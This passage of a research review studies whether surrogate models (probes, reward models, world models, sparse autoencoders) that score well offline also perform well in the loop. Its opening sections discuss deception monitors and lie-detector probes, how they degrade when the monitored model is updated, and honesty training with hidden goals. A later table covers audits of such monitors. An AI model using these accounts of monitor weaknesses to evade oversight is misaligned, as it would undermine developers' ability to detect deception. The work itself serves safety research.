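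*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) avoids the problem by describing each text by the angles between its activations and those of a few hundred reference texts. Rotating the activations doesn't change these angles. Probes trained on the angles in one model kept, on average, at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC in another, and they withstood updates better than ordinary probes. But they sometimes failed to detect a property that a probe trained on the new model could find easily.

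There is little evidence on how well deception monitors work after the monitored model is updated. Duan's four monitors do not detect deception, and they classify prompts rather than the model's behaviour, so an update could not change the correct labels. For lie detectors, the most direct evidence is a check by Hollinsworth and colleagues, who retrained the probe on the finished policy's activations. The measured rate of undetected deception stayed the same within error for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. But reinforcement learning had moved the policy to a KL divergence of only about 0.15 from its starting point, so the check is weak evidence about long training runs or a new model generation.

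Their main results also avoid the update, because the probe is applied to the original model's activations as it processes the new policy's answers. A developer could do the same but would have to run a second model. The probe would then measure how the original model responds to a text, which may differ from the new model's state when it wrote that text.

### Does the honesty result carry over?

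A finding from honesty training seems to favour scripted data. Chaurasia, Tan and Li fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short dialogues in which the model gives an answer, is asked whether it lied, and replies truthfully. One version used wrong answers that the model never gives (off-policy), and the other used the model's own mistakes on the same questions.

The off-policy version generalised much better. The researchers inserted a right or wrong answer as if the model had given it, told the model to defend the answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether it had been truthful. The off-policy model confessed 48 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after right ones, compared with only 5 points for the on-policy model. The off-policy model was also far more likely to reveal a hidden goal while acting as a tutor. However, it wrongly answered 48% of the factual questions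 that the original model had answered correctly, compared with 11% for the on-policy model, because the training also taught it to give false answers.

This result may not carry over directly to monitors, because honesty training changes how the model behaves, while training a probe leaves the model unchanged. The on-policy examples were also mistakes rather than lies, so the model may have believed the answers it was trained to disown. Chaurasia and colleagues tested this by comparing mistakes the model made rarely with ones it made often, and found little difference. But even the rare mistakes were answers the model sometimes gave, unlike the off-policy examples. All the results come from one model, and most come from a single training run.

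Unlike the honesty result, the closest evidence for monitors favours training on the model's own answers. In the FAR.AI study, probes trained on those answers scored 0.61 and 0.72 on spontaneous lies, compared with 0.54 and 0.53 for probes trained on pre-written ones. But that test used new answers to the same kind of prompt, while the honesty result concerns transfer to quite different tasks. A fair comparison would train one probe on scripted lies and another on the model's own lies about the same questions, then test both on unprompted deception in an unrelated task.

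## Whether offline error predicts performance in the loop

Developers usually have to choose among several candidate surrogates, and the easiest way is to compare their errors on held-out states from the target. This works only if the surrogate with the lower error on those states also performs better in the loop. To test this, researchers have to measure both the offline error and the closed-loop performance of many surrogates. Some of the most careful comparisons come from outside alignment.

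### Fourteen networks in a collapsing star

Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, used a simulation of a star whose core collapses under gravity. At every time step, a solver calculates how matter and neutrinos affect each other in each grid cell. The researchers trained networks to imitate this solver, replaced it with one of them, and counted the steps until the simulation reached a physically impossible state.

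This is very different from language models and human judges, and a collapsing star may amplify errors much more than they do, so the numbers do not apply to them. The design is still relevant because the researchers trained the networks open-loop and then ran them in closed loop. Measuring survival also requires no human raters, which makes it practical to test many surrogates in the loop.

An early network had an R² of 0.98 for one of its outputs, yet the simulation crashed within two steps. Small errors in a different output, the energy, had made the computed density collapse. After fixing this, the researchers compared 14 networks from two families. Narrow networks learned from the two densest cells, and broad ones from 128 cells across the whole star. All 14 took the same test, on data that none of them had seen in training:

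| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| One-step error on the common test | 0.150 | 0.023 |
| Steps survived in five training runs | 70, 73, 75, 89, 102 | 13, 21, 21, 26, 29 |

Across all 14 networks, higher error went with longer survival (rank correlation +0.73). This correlation only reflects the difference between the families, and it fell to −0.04 once the researchers controlled for family. They had earlier scored each network on its own kind of data instead of a common test, and lower error then seemed to go with longer survival. That pattern was also misleading, because the narrow networks were tested only on the two easy cells they were trained on.

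With 14 networks, a correlation of −0.04 is compatible with a true value between about −0.6 and +0.5. The study therefore shows that offline error did not reliably predict performance in the loop here, but it doesn't rule out a moderate relationship within a family.

Two networks with the same recipe, data and random seed came out slightly different because of an irreproducible divergence during training. Their offline errors differed by only 3%, but one lasted 56 steps in the loop and the other 397. The network with the lower error lasted longer, but nobody would have predicted a sevenfold difference from a 3% gap.

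Survival is itself an erratic measure, which is part of the problem. Thümmler and Kuroda ran one network, with identical weights, through two pieces of software whose results differed only by rounding of less than one part in a quadrillion per call. One run passed 2,000 steps and the other crashed at step 293. No offline score of the weights could have predicted that difference, so the pair with 56 and 397 steps is weak evidence against offline error in particular.

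Average absolute error also doesn't show whether the errors are in the same direction. In one phase of the collapse, the networks' average signed error was about a quarter of their average absolute error. In the earlier case with L = 1, the signed part grows with the number of steps n and the random part grows with √n. If the errors are normally distributed, the two parts are equal when 0.25n = 1.25√n, at 25 steps. After that, a surrogate with larger but less biased errors can drift less than one with a lower average error.

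A simulation can also become inaccurate without crashing. In another run, the real solver handled 99.88% of the cells and a network handled the rest. The simulation never crashed, but after 6,000 steps the density at the centre was 19.9% too low.

### Rankings in a simulated laboratory

Zhang (2026), in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted in a Self-Driving Microfluidics*, compared six families of models that predict the size of droplets or particles from the conditions that produce them. The task was to find conditions that give a desired size on equipment or with chemicals missing from the training data. Laboratory measurements were simulated by looking up hidden rows in published tables. After each measurement, the model was updated and proposed the next one.

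Across 107 such tasks, the ranking of the families on an ordinary random test split had an average Kendall correlation of +0.08 with their ranking in the loop (95% interval −0.04 to +0.19). Ignoring ties, that means the two rankings agree on 54% of pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. Even a ranking based on the new task's true labels reached only +0.23.

Updating the surrogates during use explains much of this result. Without updating, the surrogate families needed between 3.1 and 4.7 measurements on average. With updating from the first measurement, they needed between 2.8 and 3.4, so they differed too little for a ranking to matter much. The result therefore applies best to surrogates that keep learning during use, and less to a frozen reward model or probe.

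### World models and the plans they choose

A planner's success with a world model depends on both the model's predictions and the plans the planner considers. To separate the two, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, fixed a pool of 128 candidate plans for each starting state and executed every plan in a simulator. They then used each model to choose from the same pool, so the outcome of every choice was known.

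Further training lowered prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe, but it significantly improved the choice of plan in only 7. In one combination, on a cube-moving task, error fell by 23% and the chosen plan changed in 80% of cases. The new plan was better in 13% of cases and worse in 16%.

An error common to every plan doesn't change which plan is chosen, so Lu and colleagues fitted a straight line from predicted to true costs within each pool and measured the residual error. When the correlation r between predicted and true costs is positive, this residual is √(1 − r²) in units of the true costs' standard deviation. Across the 18 combinations, a reduction in the residual had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in choices, compared with 0.61 for a reduction in prediction error. The residual takes more work to measure, because someone has to execute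 the candidate plans to find their true costs.

*Search or Scoring?* (2026) similarly reports that about half of the squared prediction error was common to all candidates for a task, and that the median rank correlation between predicted and real costs was only 0.53.

Whether lower error predicts success also depends on how far ahead the planner must look. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared three versions of a world model whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. When the goal was 25 frames away, versions with lower error succeeded more often. When it was 100 frames away, the two most accurate versions ended farther from the goal than random actions did, and the least accurate version planned best. The comparison used one simple task and one training run per version, so the reversal could be due to chance.

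Other offline measures have had mixed results. In *World-in-World* (2025), good-looking video did not guarantee success at tasks, and responding correctly to actions mattered more. A training change in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) improved an offline measure of how the model responds to actions on three tasks, but all eight confidence intervals for the effect on planning included zero. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) used an offline "plannable range" to predict whether a planner would succeed at least 95% of the time or at most 30%. The prediction was right for seven of eight new tasks, though telling such extremes apart is easier than ranking two decent models.

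### Auditing the candidate that gets picked

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, studied surrogates that choose among designs, such as settings for a learning algorithm or architectures for a neural network. They had the true result for every design, which let them compare two kinds of audit. A conventional audit draws candidates at random and measures the share p that the surrogate overrates by more than some tolerance. A selection-aware audit imitates the way the surrogate will be used:

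1. Draw a pool of N candidates.
2. Let the surrogate pick its favourite.
3. Find the favourite's true value.
4. Repeat with new pools, and count how often the surrogate overrated its favourite.

How often a surrogate overrates random candidates is a poor guide to how often it overrates the one it picks. If a fraction p of candidates are overrated, a pool of N contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The surrogate may pick an overrated candidate whenever there is one, so its failure rate can be as high as that probability, which is 63% for p = 0.01 and N = 100. But if the overrated candidates are all mediocre and never get the top score, the failure rate is zero. Both extremes occurred in practice with two linear models from the same recipe, which overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. With pools of 1,000, the first never overrated its pick and the second always did.

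A selection-aware audit also needs fewer evaluations. A surrogate that fails in 1% of rounds has a 5% chance of completing 300 rounds without a failure, so 300 clean rounds show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If the location of the errors is unknown, a conventional audit needs about 30,000 evaluations to give the same guarantee for pools of 100, because it has to show that p is below about 0.0001.

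The 300 rounds show only that the pick is about as good as predicted. The pool may still have contained a much better candidate. To check, Ma and Zhao also evaluated a fresh random candidate in each round and recorded whether it clearly beat the pick. In one of their synthetic problems, this method took about 6,700 evaluations to certify that the surrogate would miss a clearly better candidate in at most 10% of pools of 100.

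The same comparison needed far fewer rounds to rank surrogates. Over 432 trained surrogates, its result after 120 rounds had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the value lost through poor picks. For R², the correlation was 0.59 to 0.80 on two smooth problems but only 0.33 to 0.38 on the choice of network architectures. The comparison's high correlation is unsurprising, because it samples the process it is supposed to predict. R² is more convenient, but a developer can't tell from R² alone whether it is ranking surrogates well.

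An audit result, which Ma and Zhao call a licence, applies to one trained surrogate and one source of candidates, and expires when either changes. In their tests, 120 evaluations were enough for a less demanding licence, which guarantees a minimum quality for most picks. Renewing it for a changed objective took another 120.

### Reward models on a benchmark and in training

A selection-aware audit covers best-of-n sampling with a reward model. The pool is n answers to one prompt, and people rate the answer that the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, every update changes the source of candidates, so earlier audits stop applying and new ones are needed. Audits at 20 points in a training run, with 300 ratings each, would take 6,000 ratings.

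Developers more often rely on benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scores reward models mainly by how often they pick the one good answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, this score had a correlation of 0.87 with results on seven other tests, where the same reward model chose the best of 16 answers. Offline accuracy was a good guide here, at least across a wide range of quality. But the candidate answers all came from one fixed language model, and choosing from 16 exploits a reward model's errors only mildly.

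The researchers also trained policies against 17 of the reward models with PPO. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they were built from a different language model than the policy, or trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. They also reported each policy at its best checkpoint, so their results would not show any later decline of the kind seen in the gold-reward curves.

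*R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out their reasons before judging. On one benchmark, the accuracy of the verdicts correlated at only 0.37 with the performance of the trained policies, while a score that also took the reasons into account correlated at 0.95. The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, a narrow range that weakens any correlation, but developers comparing the best available reward models will often face a range just as narrow.

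### Reconstruction and output error in interpretability

For surrogates of a network's layers, an early result suggested that reconstruction error predicts how much the network's final output changes. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the residual stream at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. When they varied the autoencoder's size and kept the number of active features fixed, the KL divergence from the original output followed a power law:

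KL = C · (reconstruction error)^γ

This power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a few small autoencoders are enough to predict how a larger one will affect the output. However, C and γ are not universal. Autoencoders with a different activation function had a different KL divergence at the same reconstruction error, and the pattern broke when the researchers changed the number of active features after training. The network also contained only one autoencoder, so that autoencoder's input was always clean. The power law therefore describes how the rest of the network responds to one error, but not how errors build up across several replaced layers.

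*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a case in which lower reconstruction error did not mean better performance in the loop. The researchers kept only the most active neurons of each MLP layer, typically 32 to 128 per token, and multiplied the layer's output by a learned matrix. These pruned layers reconstructed the original outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but the network using them had a lower KL divergence from the original. Adding more learned terms improved the reconstruction without lowering the KL divergence.

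Both results can hold because the network doesn't respond equally to all errors. For a small error vector e in a layer's output,

reconstruction error = eᵀe

KL ≈ ½ · eᵀFe

where the matrix F describes how strongly the final output responds to a change in each direction. Suppose there are two directions, with sensitivities of 0.01 and 1. A surrogate with an error of 3 in the first direction has a reconstruction error of 9 and a KL divergence of about 0.045. One with an error of 1 in the second direction has a reconstruction error of only 1, but a KL divergence of about 0.5.

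The two surrogates' errors probably differ so much because of how they were trained. The matrix learned from both reconstruction error and KL divergence, while transcoders usually learn from reconstruction and sparsity alone. The comparison therefore doesn't show that pruned neurons would still do better if transcoders received the same correction. Compensation between layers may also partly explain the low KL divergence, though a single fixed matrix per layer leaves less room for this than a whole transcoder does.

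Reconstruction still matters for tracing how a network reached an answer, because whatever a surrogate fails to reconstruct becomes an unexplained error term. Pruned neurons had higher reconstruction error than Google's transcoders at practical levels of sparsity, but not higher than another common type of transcoder.

The power law and the neuron result are compatible. Autoencoders that differ only in size probably make errors in similar directions, so a smaller error does less damage. Pruned neurons and transcoders make different kinds of error, so the total size of the error is a poor basis for comparing them. Offline error is likely to be most useful for choosing among similar surrogates, provided that their differences are large compared with the noise in the outcome. In the star simulation, the differences were too small for this.

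### Which test to run, and how often

| Surrogate | Informative test | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement model | Replace all the layers together and compare outputs, then perturb both networks | Prompts, which are cheap, and training runs |
| World model used for planning | Execute a fixed pool of plans, then let the planner act in the environment | Starting states and training runs |
| Reward model for best-of-n | Have people rate the top-scoring answers | Pools of answers |
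| Reward model for reinforcement learning | Train a policy and have people rate its answers at several checkpoints | Whole policy training runs |
| Monitor | Check a random sample of the cases it let through | Cases, after every change to the watched model |

One training run per design is rarely enough to compare designs. Thümmler and Kuroda first concluded from single runs that doubling a network's width shortened survival, but with five runs each, the medians were 22 and 21 steps. A rank test on three runs against three can't reach the usual 5% significance level, because every run of one design will outlast every run of the other by chance 10% of the time. That chance falls to 2.9% with four runs each and 0.8% with five. Four runs per design are the minimum, and are enough only when the difference is large.

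Detecting small differences in success rates takes many more trials. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a planner that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 92% of the time, researchers need about 3,200 independent episodes for each. They need fewer if both planners start from the same states and tend to fail on the same ones. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 between an offline score and performance takes about 30 surrogates from one family. That is practical for probes and small transcoders, but it takes a lot of compute for reward models if each one requires several policy training runs.

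Auditing a monitor involves the same arithmetic, but the failures may be much rarer. If a developer checks 300 randomly chosen cases that the monitor let through and finds nothing wrong, the rate of bad behaviour among such cases is probably below 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to check about 30,000 cases and would need a reliable way to recognise deception.

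## Experiments that train the surrogate on its own states

Auditing shows a developer how a surrogate behaves in the loop but does not improve it. The natural remedy is to train the surrogate on the states its own errors produce. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) made an early attempt with neural language models in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. At each step of a training sentence, the model receives at random either the true previous word or a word sampled from its own predictions. The share of sampled words rises during training, but the target is always the next word of the recorded sentence.

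In the same year Ferenc Huszár objected, in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, that this objective is inconsistent, meaning that even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, training does not converge to the distribution that produced the sentences. Suppose half of all sentences are "hot tea" and the other half "cold milk". If the recorded sentence is "hot tea" and the model samples "cold" as the first word, training rewards it for continuing with "tea". When a share m of first words comes from the model, the best prediction after "hot" gives "tea" a probability of only 1 − m/2. At m = 0.5, a quarter of the model's sentences are "hot milk" or "cold tea". At m = 1, the second word no longer depends on the first, and a model that had learned the two sentences perfectly would unlearn them.

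DAgger also trains on the learner's own states, but it asks the expert what should follow "cold", and the expert answers "milk". The fault in scheduled sampling is therefore its target, and the objection does not rule out training on sampled words.

### States, targets and gradients

Training a surrogate on its own states requires choosing which states to use, what target to give the surrogate in each one, and whether to pass gradients through the loop so that training adjusts an early output to improve a later one. Many experiments change two or three of these choices at once, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

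The choice of target matters most for replacement models. Let f be an original layer, x its input in the unaltered network, and x′ the input that reaches its surrogate after earlier surrogates have made their errors. Researchers can choose among three targets:

| Target | What an ideal learner ends up computing | Room for compensation |
|---|---|---|
| f(x′), the original layer's answer on the drifted input | The original layer | None, if each layer trains separately |
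| f(x), the original layer's answer on the clean input | The original layer plus a repair of earlier errors | As much as the errors are predictable |
| The original network's final output | Anything that later layers turn into the right answer | The most |

With squared error, a flexible surrogate that trains on the clean answer learns

g(x′) = E[f(x) | x′]

which is the average of the clean answers over all the clean inputs that could have led to x′. If the drift is small and systematic, x′ almost determines x, and the surrogate learns to undo the earlier error before it computes f. If x′ reveals little about x, the surrogate learns an average of unrelated answers, as in the example of the hot milk. Recorded targets should thus work while a surrogate is still close to the recording, and do harm once it has wandered off.

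Such a repair improves a world model but makes a replacement layer less faithful. Training on f(x′) avoids this loss of faithfulness. A sparse surrogate still can't match f exactly, but it learns to apply its few active features to the inputs that occur in use.

The problem can return if gradients pass between layers. Training can then also lower the loss at layer 2 by changing the surrogate for layer 1, for example by shifting x′ towards inputs on which the second surrogate happens to be accurate. This could occur even with f(x′) as the target. Stopping the gradients between layers means that training adjusts each surrogate only to meet its own target. But when the final output is the only target, gradients have to pass through the later layers, because the surrogate would otherwise receive no training signal.

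### One autoencoder in an otherwise original network

Sparse autoencoders were the first interpretability surrogates for which researchers compared several of these targets. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, inserted one autoencoder into the residual stream of GPT-2 small, about halfway up. They trained one version to reconstruct the activations at that point, a second to minimise the KL divergence between the final outputs of the altered and the original network, and a third to match both the final output and the original activations at all later layers. All three versions also had a sparsity penalty. The table compares autoencoders that damaged the network's predictions to a similar degree:

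| Training target | Active features per token | Features in use overall | Increase in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the same layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Final output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Final output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Autoencoders trained on the final output thus needed fewer than half as many active features as the ordinary one for the same effect. Giving the ordinary autoencoder a larger dictionary or twice the data did not noticeably narrow the gap. But the version trained on the final output alone reproduced the activations of later layers much worse than the ordinary one. The altered network produced similar outputs through different internal computations, which is the risk described in the table of targets. Adding the later activations to the loss removed most of this difference while keeping most of the gain in sparsity.

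These autoencoders never trained on their own errors, because a single autoencoder run on fixed text always receives a clean input. Its error passes to the later original layers and can return to the autoencoder only if the altered network generates its own text. The experiment therefore changes the training target and the path of the gradients, but not the states the autoencoder trains on.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the gain does not require a full training run with the new target. He trained autoencoders on reconstruction as usual and switched to a combined loss for only the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical run:

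½ · (squared error + α · KL), with α = squared error / KL

Recomputing α for every batch gives the two loss terms equal weight. Without this rescaling, one can be 50 to 1,000 times larger than the other, and a sparsity penalty chosen for the first phase would no longer suit the second. The short fine-tune closed 20 to 50% of the gap in cross-entropy between the altered and the original network. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same data with 40, 80 or 160 active features, in about half the time. With 20 active features, it did worse and had not fully converged.

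Karvonen also tried other repairs, such as small trainable adapters in the language model or a linear correction after the autoencoder. Each helped on its own, but adding one after the fine-tune gave almost no further improvement. Even a rank-2 adapter on the autoencoder, which can change its weights in only two directions, captured more than half of the benefit. The repairs therefore seem to remove the same, rather simple error. This fits the earlier observation that a network responds strongly to errors in some directions and hardly at all in others. Ordinary training treats all directions alike, and brief training on the final output may be enough to show which ones matter.

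Lower cross-entropy did not consistently make the features more useful for interpretation. On SAEBench, a set of tests for autoencoders, the fine-tune improved some scores of ReLU autoencoders. Single features matched known concepts better, and interventions more cleanly separated related facts, such as a city's country and its language. The same autoencoders became worse at removing a spurious cue from a classifier. Reducing the error terms in a circuit diagram is a good reason to use the fine-tune, but whether it also produces cleaner concepts needs to be tested directly.

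### Replacing every layer and training on the result

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, did train surrogates on inputs that carried earlier surrogates' errors. They wanted to know what changes inside a language model when developers train it to reason at length. They took a reasoning model, swapped each of its MLPs for the one from the model it came from, and added a transcoder beside it. With ĥ for the altered residual stream after attention, each layer computes

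ĥ + MLP_base(ĥ) + T(ĥ)

so the transcoder T only has to supply the difference that reasoning training made.

Hu and colleagues trained all the transcoders together inside the altered network, using its final output and the original network's activations at every layer as targets. Both targets still allow the transcoders to compensate for one another's errors. To limit this, the researchers added a bridging loss. At each layer, they fed the altered network's activations into the rest of the original network, fed the original's activations into the rest of the altered one, and penalised any change in the final output. Each transcoder therefore has to work after original layers as well as after other transcoders.

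In the 7-billion-parameter model without transcoders, the most likely token differed from the reasoning model's 28.5% of the time. Transcoders with an average of 0.1 active features per token per layer reduced this rate to 13.6%, and an average of 10 active features reduced it to 9.2%. Fine-tuning all the MLP weights on the same data reduced it to 8.5%. The networks with transcoders stayed coherent over answers of about 13,000 tokens on competition mathematics, where errors can build up through the layers and through the text. In a 32-billion-parameter pair, the network with transcoders came close to the reasoning model's accuracy on reasoning problems.

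Hu and colleagues then replaced only the first k layers, only the last k, or a single one. Divergence from the reasoning model's output fell as they kept more original layers. In the four-layer model described earlier, by contrast, transcoders trained on propagating errors failed on clean inputs. The result is good evidence against strong compensation, though the bridging loss had already trained the transcoders on similar mixtures of original and replaced layers. The task was also easier than a full replacement, because the base MLPs produced most of the output and left only small errors to compensate for.

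### A compressed memory that writes long answers

*Looped Latent Attention* (O'Neill and Reid, 2026) offers the most direct comparison for errors that build up through text. O'Neill and Reid studied Ouro-1.4B, a language model that runs the same 24 layers four times for every token. On each pass, the attention module in each layer stores numbers called keys and values, which the model uses to process later tokens. Storing them for all four passes takes a great deal of memory, so O'Neill and Reid trained a surrogate for this store. It compresses the keys and values from all four passes into one short code and reconstructs them when they are needed. The rest of the model did not change.

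In the first stage, the surrogate trained on fixed text. The loss was the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the compressed model after the same preceding words, together with a term for matching the attention outputs. In the second stage, the compressed model wrote its own answers, and the original model gave its prediction at every point in them:

off-policy loss = E[KL(original ‖ compressed)], after words from the original model

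on-policy loss = E[KL(original ‖ compressed)], after words from the compressed model

No gradient passes through the choice of words. Huszár's objection does not apply because the original model supplies a new prediction for whatever the compressed model writes, as the expert does in DAgger.

The two versions then answered problems from the mathematics test MATH-500, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens. The original model solved 74% and gave no recognisable final answer to 2%.

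| Compression | Accuracy, off-policy | Accuracy, on-policy | No answer, off-policy | No answer, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2× | 46% | 70% | 21% | 6% |
| 4× | 43% | 66% | 15% | 3% |
| 5.3× | 53% | 69% | 12% | 3% |
| 10.7× | 65% | 69% | 9% | 7% |
| 21.3× | 66% | 62% | 11% | 5% |

At 3.2× compression, the off-policy version fell further behind the original model as answers got longer, as expected if errors compound, and in the longest group it often failed to finish. The original model's accuracy declined only gently with length, presumably because harder problems need longer solutions, and the on-policy version stayed close to it at every length. On short arithmetic problems, an off-policy surrogate with 4× compression had scored 80%, about the same as the original model, so a test with short answers could have missed the fault.

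Oddly, off-policy accuracy was higher at 21.3× compression than at 4×, although the surrogate had far less room to store information. Elsewhere, O'Neill and Reid report 72% on the same test at 3.2×, where this table has 46%. Chance can't explain that gap on 200 problems, so the off-policy result must depend heavily on the particular training run or test set-up. The on-policy surrogates also had a second stage of training, which may have improved accuracy regardless of the text used. The direction of the effect is plausible, and the changes in unfinished answers support it, but the 24-point gain at 3.2× is probably not typical.

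At 21.3×, on-policy training halved the number of unfinished answers but didn't raise accuracy. O'Neill and Reid conclude that the smallest codes had already lost information needed to solve the problems. Training a surrogate on its own states can teach it to avoid mistakes or recover from them, but can't add capacity. The theorems express the same limit through realisability.

### World models that practise on their own predictions

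A world model has no original that can answer questions about an imagined scene, so developers usually fall back on the recording. Yang and colleagues did this for their navigation model. During training, the model predicted up to 16 frames in a row, each from its own earlier predictions, and the target at each step was the recorded frame in compressed form. A comparison model received the same number of additional training steps on true histories. The table gives the average error of the routes that a planner chose with each model, over four datasets:

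| Time ahead | True histories | Own predictions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 1.134 | 1.119 | 1.3% |
| 1 second | 1.884 | 1.854 | 1.6% |
| 1.5 seconds | 2.607 | 2.551 | 2.1% |
| 2 seconds | 3.332 | 3.255 | 2.3% |

The benefit grew with how far ahead the model predicted, as expected if the training reduces compounding errors, but it remained small. The error at two seconds fell by 9.8%, 5.6% and 3.3% on three datasets and rose by 0.9% on off-road driving. Drift may not have been the planner's main problem over such a short time. Changing the planner so that a faster model first screened the candidate routes produced almost as large an improvement.

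Yang and colleagues also compared two training targets for the faster model, which predicts up to eight frames ahead in one jump. The target was either the recorded frame at the end of the jump or the frame that the slower model had reached step by step. The planner's error was 3.246 with the recorded frame and 3.192 with the slower model's prediction. The slower model makes the final choice among the routes that pass the screening, so training the faster model to match it may help this planner more than training on the recorded frames.

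Adding random noise to a model's inputs during training is a less compute-intensive way to prepare it for its own mistakes. The developer hopes that the noise resembles the errors the model will make. *FeelWorld* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined small random noise with four-step rollouts to train a model that predicts what a robot will see and feel. Its images were hardly worse after 80 predicted steps than after one, with perceptual error (LPIPS) rising from 0.055 to 0.062, while those of a model without touch drifted badly. This result can't be attributed to the noise, because no comparison removed the noise or the rollouts. A simpler version that used both but combined sight and touch more crudely also drifted over long runs, so noise and short rollouts were not enough by themselves.

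### Correcting drift in generated video

Random noise may also be the wrong kind of disturbance. In *Clean Forcing*, Wang, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured how a drifted history affects a model that generates video in chunks, producing each chunk by gradually removing noise from a random start. They gave the model the same half-finished chunk twice, once after a clean history and once after a history the model had generated itself, and compared its predictions of how to continue. About 95% of the difference stayed the same when they repeated the measurement with other random noise. The errors thus mostly pointed in a consistent direction, so noise without a preferred direction imitates them poorly, but a second network could learn to predict and remove them.

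Wang and colleagues left the video model frozen and trained a small correction to its weights, with 0.4% as many parameters. They did this in three steps:

1. Let the uncorrected model generate drifted videos. Train the correction so that the model, given a drifted history, makes the prediction that the frozen model makes from a clean history.
2. Generate new videos with the correction switched on, add them to the old ones, and continue training on both. This is DAgger's pooling of data.
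3. Add each corrected prediction to the history, measure the remaining error in the next chunk, and let the gradient pass back through the prediction. The correction thereby learns to avoid errors that would cause trouble one chunk later.

The same model can generate the clean histories. When it generates all the frames of a five-second clip jointly, the clip doesn't drift, because no part is generated as a continuation of another.

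In a small test that extended held-out clips by about 12 seconds, the first step removed 66% of the drift in colour saturation, the first two together removed 70%, and all three removed 73%. The test used only five clips and three random seeds, so differences of a few points are uncertain, but a score for image quality late in the video rose from 36.9 after the first step to 60.5 after the third. A larger test used 128 prompts and 50-second videos. Drift, measured as the quality of the first fifth of the video minus that of the whole, was 11.3 without correction, 4.8 after the first step and 1.7 after all three. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from training on the drifted states of the uncorrected model, and one third from training with the correction in the loop.

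A frozen picture would also have no drift, so Wang and colleagues checked for motion. The corrected videos had more motion than the uncorrected ones. Adding noise to the history during generation, a training-free remedy proposed by other researchers, left drift at 12.1, no better than without correction.

The method's success depended on the choice of target. In the working version, the half-finished chunk always comes from the drifted video, so the clean prediction concerns the scene that the model is generating. When Wang and colleagues took the chunk from a real recording instead, they sometimes paired a generated history with a different scene, and drift increased. Huszár's objection applies to video too, since the recording is no longer the right continuation once the model's output has diverged from it. A method that only pushed the generated videos to resemble the right distribution,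 with no clean reference for the particular scene, removed none of the drift.

### Relabelling what the optimiser likes

When a surrogate guides a search, its own states are the candidates the search proposes, and there are usually too many to label. In *Online Surrogate Repair*, Feng, Torr and Andreis (2026) asked which of them to label. They built 40 artificial design problems with known answers, gave a surrogate 100 or 1,000 labelled designs, and used different rules to choose 32 more to label. The surrogate took labelled examples as part of its input, so each new label took effect without retraining. They measured regret, which is how far the surrogate's top-ranked design falls short of the best one, scaled to be comparable across problems.

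| Rule for choosing the next label | Reduction in regret | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest optimistic estimate (90th percentile) | 0.424 | −0.0002 |
| Highest expected improvement | 0.409 | 0.0011 |
| The surrogate's current favourite | 0.387 | −0.0017 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 0.063 | 0.0046 |
| Random | 0.052 | 0.0045 |

Expected improvement is E[max(y − y_best, 0)], where y is the surrogate's uncertain prediction for a design and y_best is the best result measured so far. The first three rules hardly changed the surrogate's average error, but they removed the overrated designs that would have misled the search. The last two reduced the average error slightly but left most of those designs in place, so a developer who compared the rules by held-out error would have chosen the wrong one.

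The timing of the labels also mattered. In 20 further problems, a language-model agent searched for 200 rounds with the surrogate's feedback. Average regret was 0.143 without repair, 0.098 when all 32 labels came before the search and 0.055 when they were spread over it. Labels that arrive during the search can correct errors that the agent has just begun to exploit. In another run, the design the agent chose in each round received a true label, 200 labels in all, and regret was 0.076. The uncertainty ranges for 0.055 and 0.076 overlap, but the 168 extra labels clearly did not help much.

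On a materials benchmark, 32 targeted labels led to as many discoveries as labelling in every round, which used six to seven times as many labels. The "true" labels came from a stronger learned model, which is also a surrogate.

For reward models, this suggests asking people to rate the answers that the reward model ranks first, or might rank first, rather than a random sample from the latest policy. Iterated retraining already draws its comparisons from the new policy, so targeting would further narrow which of that policy's answers people rate. Feng and colleagues have not tried the method with reinforcement learning, and a reward model needs retraining before a new label has any effect. During a search, their rules choose only among designs the agent has proposed, so people would still not label answers that the reward model underrates and the policy has stopped writing.

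### What the remedies cost

Teacher forcing is fast because a transformer can train on every position of a recorded text in a single pass. Training on its own text is slower because the model must first generate it one token at a time, so an answer of 2,000 tokens takes 2,000 sequential passes. Developers therefore keep rollouts short. The robot model with touch sensing trained on rollouts of four steps and then ran for 80.

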